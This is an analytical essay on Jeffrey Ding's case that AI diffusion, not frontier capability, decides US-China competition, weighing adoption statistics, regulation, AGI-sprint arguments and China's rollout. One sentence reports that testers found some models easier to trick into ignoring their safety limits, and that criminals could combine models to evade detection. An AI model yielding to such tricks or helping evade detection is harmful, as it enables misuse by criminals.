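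By April 2026, Chan estimated the lag at several months or more, so "years, not months" no longer holds. A rule that delays American models by two months hardly matters with a three-year lead, but it uses up a third of a six-month lead. Many safety rules would cause a shorter delay, since a lab can continue its research while testers examine a finished model. Ding's conclusion may still be right for modest rules, but it needs better support than the 2023 estimate.

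His advice on chips is also in tension with this argument. He attributed China's lag partly to its trouble getting chips, and export controls add to that trouble. If Washington relaxed the controls, as he would like, regulation at home would become somewhat riskier.

Ding has since given another reason to regulate. He told UBS that safety fears had slowed the spread of technologies such as nuclear power, and that more prudent regulation might have led some countries to use more nuclear power in the long run. A serious AI accident could also make the public distrust AI for years, so a good safety rule could speed up adoption. But the nuclear example can also support the worry that regulators will respond to an accident with rules so costly that firms stop building.

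### Channels between scientists

Ding recommends that American and Chinese scientists build working relationships on AI safety before a crisis makes them necessary. He bases this on his research into nuclear safety, published in 2024 as "Keep Your Enemies Safer". The United States and the Soviet Union shared some nuclear safety information during the Cold War, because an accidental detonation anywhere would have threatened both. Sharing safety techniques often requires scientists to explain know-how that nobody has written down, and they will only do so if they trust each other.

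Wang asked Ding whether the comparison works, since an AI failure may be much harder to see than a nuclear explosion. He replied with the example of an autonomous military drone that enters contested waters because of an error or a hack. Both governments would want a way to verify what had happened and to calm the situation. This is a good answer for military accidents, but it is less helpful for civilian AI, where a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it a better product, and sharing it would help a competitor. Scientists could avoid some of this problem by sharing testing methods and accident reports first.

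Chan also favors shared safety protocols and possibly communication channels. American government testers found that Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safety limits, and a criminal could combine models from both countries to evade detection. By October 2026 the two governments had a new AI dialogue, which the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026) discusses. Ding proposes something more modest at a lower level, which could perhaps continue when relations between the governments are bad.

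### The Trump administration's AI Action Plan

The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan identifies slow adoption as a key bottleneck for AI, which is close to Ding's view. He gave the plan some credit for this in an early 2026 interview, South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA*. But he compared it to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out", and said the administration had done much more harm than good to America's ability to spread AI over the coming decades.

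A few months later, Ding told UBS that his greatest concern about American policy was that the country was restricting international talent while also disinvesting from higher education. He mentioned international students, educational mobility programs and community colleges. Doing both is worse than doing either alone, because a country that admits fewer foreign engineers needs to train more of its own.

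The administration also means something different by diffusion than Ding does. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so the goal was to export American chips, software and standards. Ding mostly means adoption by firms inside the United States. A government could succeed at exports while small American manufacturers still had nobody to install the software.

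Ding's forecast spans decades, so nobody can test it yet, and the plan's measures could help adoption more than he expects. But even if the next administration writes a new adoption plan within a year, an engineer who has already studied and settled in Canada may never move to the United States.

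## Could rapid AI progress or China's own adoption drive undercut the advice?

Most of Ding's program would take decades to produce results. It would be a poor use of money if AI settled the contest between the United States and China within a few years. Some of it would also need rethinking if China turned out to be much better at adopting AI than he believes.

### The case for a sprint

Ding told the South China Morning Post that many people in US national security expect the first country to build AGI to gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. He borrowed the phrase "God-like powers" from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, to describe the AGI they have in mind.

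This view is most plausible if AI can speed up AI research. Suppose two labs in rival countries follow the same path six months apart, and the leader's AI becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. By the time the rival reaches that point, the leader has done work that would have taken a year at the old pace, so the gap in capability has doubled. If each generation of AI speeds up research again, the gap keeps growing.

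Measured in time, though, the rival in this example never falls more than six months behind. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to do something the rival can't undo, or if the rival can't keep pace, perhaps because it is short of chips. This is one reason believers in the sprint care so much about export controls.

Rapid research would also threaten Ding's timetable for adoption. In his account, diffusion is slow because people have to invent complementary products, rearrange the work and train each other. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them, but a very capable AI might do much of that work. In that case, winning the race to invent it would also speed up its adoption.

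Ding replies that general-purpose technologies have always taken a long time to pay off. Electricity didn't raise American productivity until about four decades after the first dynamo, because the gains depended on complementary innovations such as steam turbines. He sees no obvious finish line in such a contest. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* likewise argues that AGI would not shock the economy, since AI affects the economy only once firms adopt it widely.

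This is a good reply to predictions of sudden economic dominance. But the four decades come from electricity, which needed power stations, wires and new buildings, whereas most American firms already have the computers and internet connections they need for AI. The reply is also weaker against the military argument, because a government could gain a lot from using AI in a few laboratories and command centers before the technology spread through the economy.

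Governments may act on the sprint view whether or not it is true. A RAND study compares the race to AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country hurries for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats the competition as both a sprint and a marathon, and subtracts the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption from what a country gains in the marathon. This approach seems sensible for a government that doesn't know how fast AI will develop. Training and advisory programs cost little compared with frontier AI, so it can probably afford both.

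### How fast is AI spreading?

AI models are improving much faster than electric motors did. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, this was about 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla calculates from METR's data that the figure has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. If that continued for four years, 12 hours would become about two and a half years of full-time work.

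Many workers have taken up AI quickly too. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. The figures for firms vary widely. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* both report results from the Census Bureau's biweekly survey of employers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives the share of American firms using AI.

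| American firms using AI | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In producing goods or services (Census Bureau) | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| In any business function (Census Bureau) | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| In any business function (Census Bureau) | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Any current use (survey of executives) | Around the end of 2025 | 78% |

The executives' 78% and the Census Bureau's 17.3% come from about the same time. The Bureau counts a shop with three employees the same as a company with thousands, and it asks only about the last two weeks. The executive survey presumably reached larger firms, which are more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Bureau's data that by October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

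For testing Ding's theory, the Census Bureau's older question was the better one. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that said yes had risen from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. When the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, measured adoption jumped to about 18%. By this rough comparison, more than four in ten of the firms using AI weren't using it to produce what they sell. The Bureau no longer asks the narrower question, so nobody can say how much of the growth in 2026 was in production. (In October 2026 it also renamed AI "Super Intelligence or SI" in the questionnaire, because of an executive order. The next results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.)

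At the pace of the past year, half of American employers would be using AI by about the end of 2029. That would be far faster than electricity spread, but starting to use AI is the easy part. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or just under half a percent a year. That would be a respectable gain, but far smaller than the sprint view predicts.

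National statistics don't show a boom yet either. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, though by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But a single quarter can mislead, and over the whole year the increase was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average of 2.2% a year that the Bureau had reported early in 2026 for the current business cycle. AI may still be helping, since growth without it could have been lower.

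Ding was right that wide use would come well before large gains in output. But these numbers are weaker evidence against the sprint view than they might seem, because its supporters expect the big effects only after AI can carry out research and whole projects by itself. Both sides could have predicted roughly what happened in 2026. A better test would be to measure how long firms take to get from their first use of AI to their first measurable gains, and whether that time shrinks as the models improve.

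### Military and cyber power

Ding told the senators that his argument about diffusion had less bearing on military power and supply chains. That is a large exception, because those two subjects take up much of Washington's attention on AI. If a country can't buy advanced chips, for instance, community colleges won't solve that problem soon.

He added that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it to all its branches and units. For this he cited "Engines of Power" (2023), a paper he wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Ding and Dafoe argue from the history of electricity that general-purpose technologies have broad and delayed effects on military power. Armed forces find many uses for such a technology over time, and they gain indirectly when it makes civilian industry more productive.

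Cyberattacks may be an exception to this pattern. If a new model is much better at breaking into computer networks, an attacker could use that ability almost at once, without waiting decades for complementary inventions.

Ding and Dafoe's argument could hold for armed forces as a whole but not for this part of them. A government that mainly fears cyberattacks in the next two years has good reason to care who has the best model. But the best model doesn't stay ahead for long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier.

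Defenders therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. They need to use that time to get fixes into hospitals, water utilities and small companies, many of which have no security staff to spare. This is a diffusion problem, and the technicians and advisers Ding wants would help with it.

### Would firms still need engineers?

Ding's case for training many ordinary engineers depends on somebody having to fit AI to each workplace. In the earlier example of 200,000 firms, 50,000 engineers needed two years. If better tools cut each job from six months to two weeks, the same engineers would need only eight weeks. Lower costs would also bring in firms that couldn't have afforded an engineer before, so demand for engineers might not fall that far. Still, a college that starts a four-year degree in installing AI takes a real risk that demand will fall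 before its first students graduate.

The study of Chinese online merchants by Barwick and colleagues is the best evidence that small firms can sometimes do without their own engineers. The platform began testing its AI system in March 2024. Merchants could use it to produce listing titles, images and videos from April, and to get daily performance reports, comparisons with competitors and help with customer service from July. The system cost 99 yuan (about $14) a month after a free first month.

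Barwick and colleagues had monthly records for each firm from October 2023 to July 2025, including its use of the AI. If an adopter's sales rose from 100 to 180 while those of a similar firm without the AI rose from 100 to 120, they would attribute a gain of about 50% to the AI, because 180 is 50% more than 120. Monthly sales rose by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%, so the average order hardly changed in size.

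Matching can't rule out that merchants adopted AI just as they were about to grow anyway. Barwick and colleagues' second method, instrumental variables, addresses this by using differences in adoption that shouldn't depend on a merchant's own prospects. They also found that AI expanded the market, so adopters weren't just taking customers from other merchants.

This doesn't mean that AI would raise sales by half at a clinic or a machine shop. The merchants already ran their businesses on the platform's software, so the platform had their data and could offer them the AI directly. A machine shop may not be able to fill more orders without buying another machine, however well it describes its products. The headline result is also for sales rather than output per worker, though adopters did spend less staff time on each order. The platform still needed engineers, but it employed them centrally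 so that each merchant didn't have to.

Users may need good judgment even where they don't need engineering skills. Barwick and colleagues cite research by Otis and colleagues (2026) on an AI business assistant that helped high-performing entrepreneurs and hurt low-performing ones, because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice. This fits Ding's emphasis on skills, but it supports teaching managers and shopkeepers to evaluate AI's advice, which is different from the training he usually has in mind.

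### China's adoption, then and now

Ding's picture of China as a slow adopter relies on data that predates ChatGPT. He told the senators in 2023 that China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States, on the International Telecommunication Union's index of access to and use of information technology. That index was from 2017. His figures for cloud adoption in the two countries were from 2018, and his count of universities active in AI research (29 in China and 159 in the United States) was from 2020 and 2021.

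In 2024, Ding repeated the first two comparisons in *China's AI Implementation Gap* and added some evidence on language models. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone had reported that many industrial companies didn't really use these models, partly because adapting one to a particular industry cost too much. Ding acknowledged that other countries had the same problem. In an April 2024 survey, only 7% of American respondents used ChatGPT every day. He warned against confusing casual experiments with serious adoption.

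Chinese consumers have since taken up AI very fast. According to China Innovation Watch, 602 million people, or 42.8% of the population, used generative AI in the six months to December 2025. This was more than double the number a year earlier. The Chinese percentage includes children and pensioners, so it isn't comparable with the 54.6% of working-age Americans that the publication uses to conclude that China is behind. If two-thirds of Chinese people and nine-tenths of the users are of working age, the comparable rate is about 58%, slightly above the American one.

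Using a chatbot once in six months is the sort of casual use that Ding warned about. The Wire China also reported that China's top models had fewer regular users than leading American ones. The number of people using the Chinese models is hard to know, because people can download and adapt models such as Qwen and DeepSeek without telling the developers.

Surveys of firms don't settle whether China leads the United States in AI diffusion. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate* reported that in a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and a research firm, 83% of Chinese companies had adopted generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But only 19% of the Chinese companies had fully implemented it, compared with 24% of the American ones. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the comparative data as contradictory and considers it unclear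 whether China has an advantage in diffusion.

The evidence for China is better in heavy industry and robotics. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports on a RAND comparison of companies that develop AI. Chinese companies were more involved in robotics, autonomous driving, manufacturing, transportation and energy, while American companies were more concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. Because the comparison covers only developers, it shows what Chinese companies are trying to sell to factories, but it doesn't show how much the factories have changed.

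Some analysts now think China is good at spreading AI, contrary to Ding's view. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI at scale. Asia Society regards diffusion capacity as China's advantage, because China's leading AI companies also own the super-apps that hundreds of millions of people use to shop and pay. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute was more doubtful in an October 2026 Hoover Institution discussion of why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume.

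The point about super-apps is persuasive for consumers and online merchants, but it doesn't refute Ding's argument. He told the senators that China was good at large rollouts such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, and he claimed that these successes didn't represent the rest of the economy.

The Chinese government has made AI adoption an official goal. Its "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, ranges from scientific research to medical diagnosis and companionship. It aims for over 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, considers the goals ambitious but finds the sections on data, computing power and talent fairly vague and largely a repetition of existing policy. Such targets also give local officials a reason to count installations, whether or not anyone gets much use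 out of them.

### Would a stronger China change the advice?

By December 2026, the 2023 statement that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months" was even more outdated than when Chan wrote in April. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The real gap between the two countries could be larger than three months, because Raschka could compare only released models and benchmarks miss some weaknesses, but it is very unlikely to be years.

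This undermines Ding's advice to keep calm, which he based partly on the expectation that America's lead in capabilities would last, but it weakens his main argument much less. If Chinese labs can match an American model within three months, the United States gains little lasting advantage from building it first, and more depends on how each country's firms use roughly equal models. Those who favor racing would answer that a three-month lead may be enough once AI research speeds up sharply.

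Successful adoption in China would make Ding's goal more urgent, and American firms would still need AI just as much. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva (2026) argues that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy are both pushing Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. If they succeed, Washington can't count on the Chinese diffusion deficit that Ding found in the 2020 Global Innovation Index.

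But China's success could weaken the case for Ding's methods. He thinks countries adopt a technology quickly mainly because they have a broad base of engineering skills, and his 2024 essay cited an official Chinese estimate that the country was short 5 million AI workers. If China still spread AI faster, through a few huge platforms and government targets, a skills shortage would seem to matter less than he thinks. The United States might then do better to get AI into the software that small firms already use than to pay for more college courses.

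China may also have trained many more AI engineers since 2021, in which case rapid adoption would support Ding's theory. Nobody can tell from his count of 29 universities whether this happened, so an updated count that included vocational colleges would be useful.
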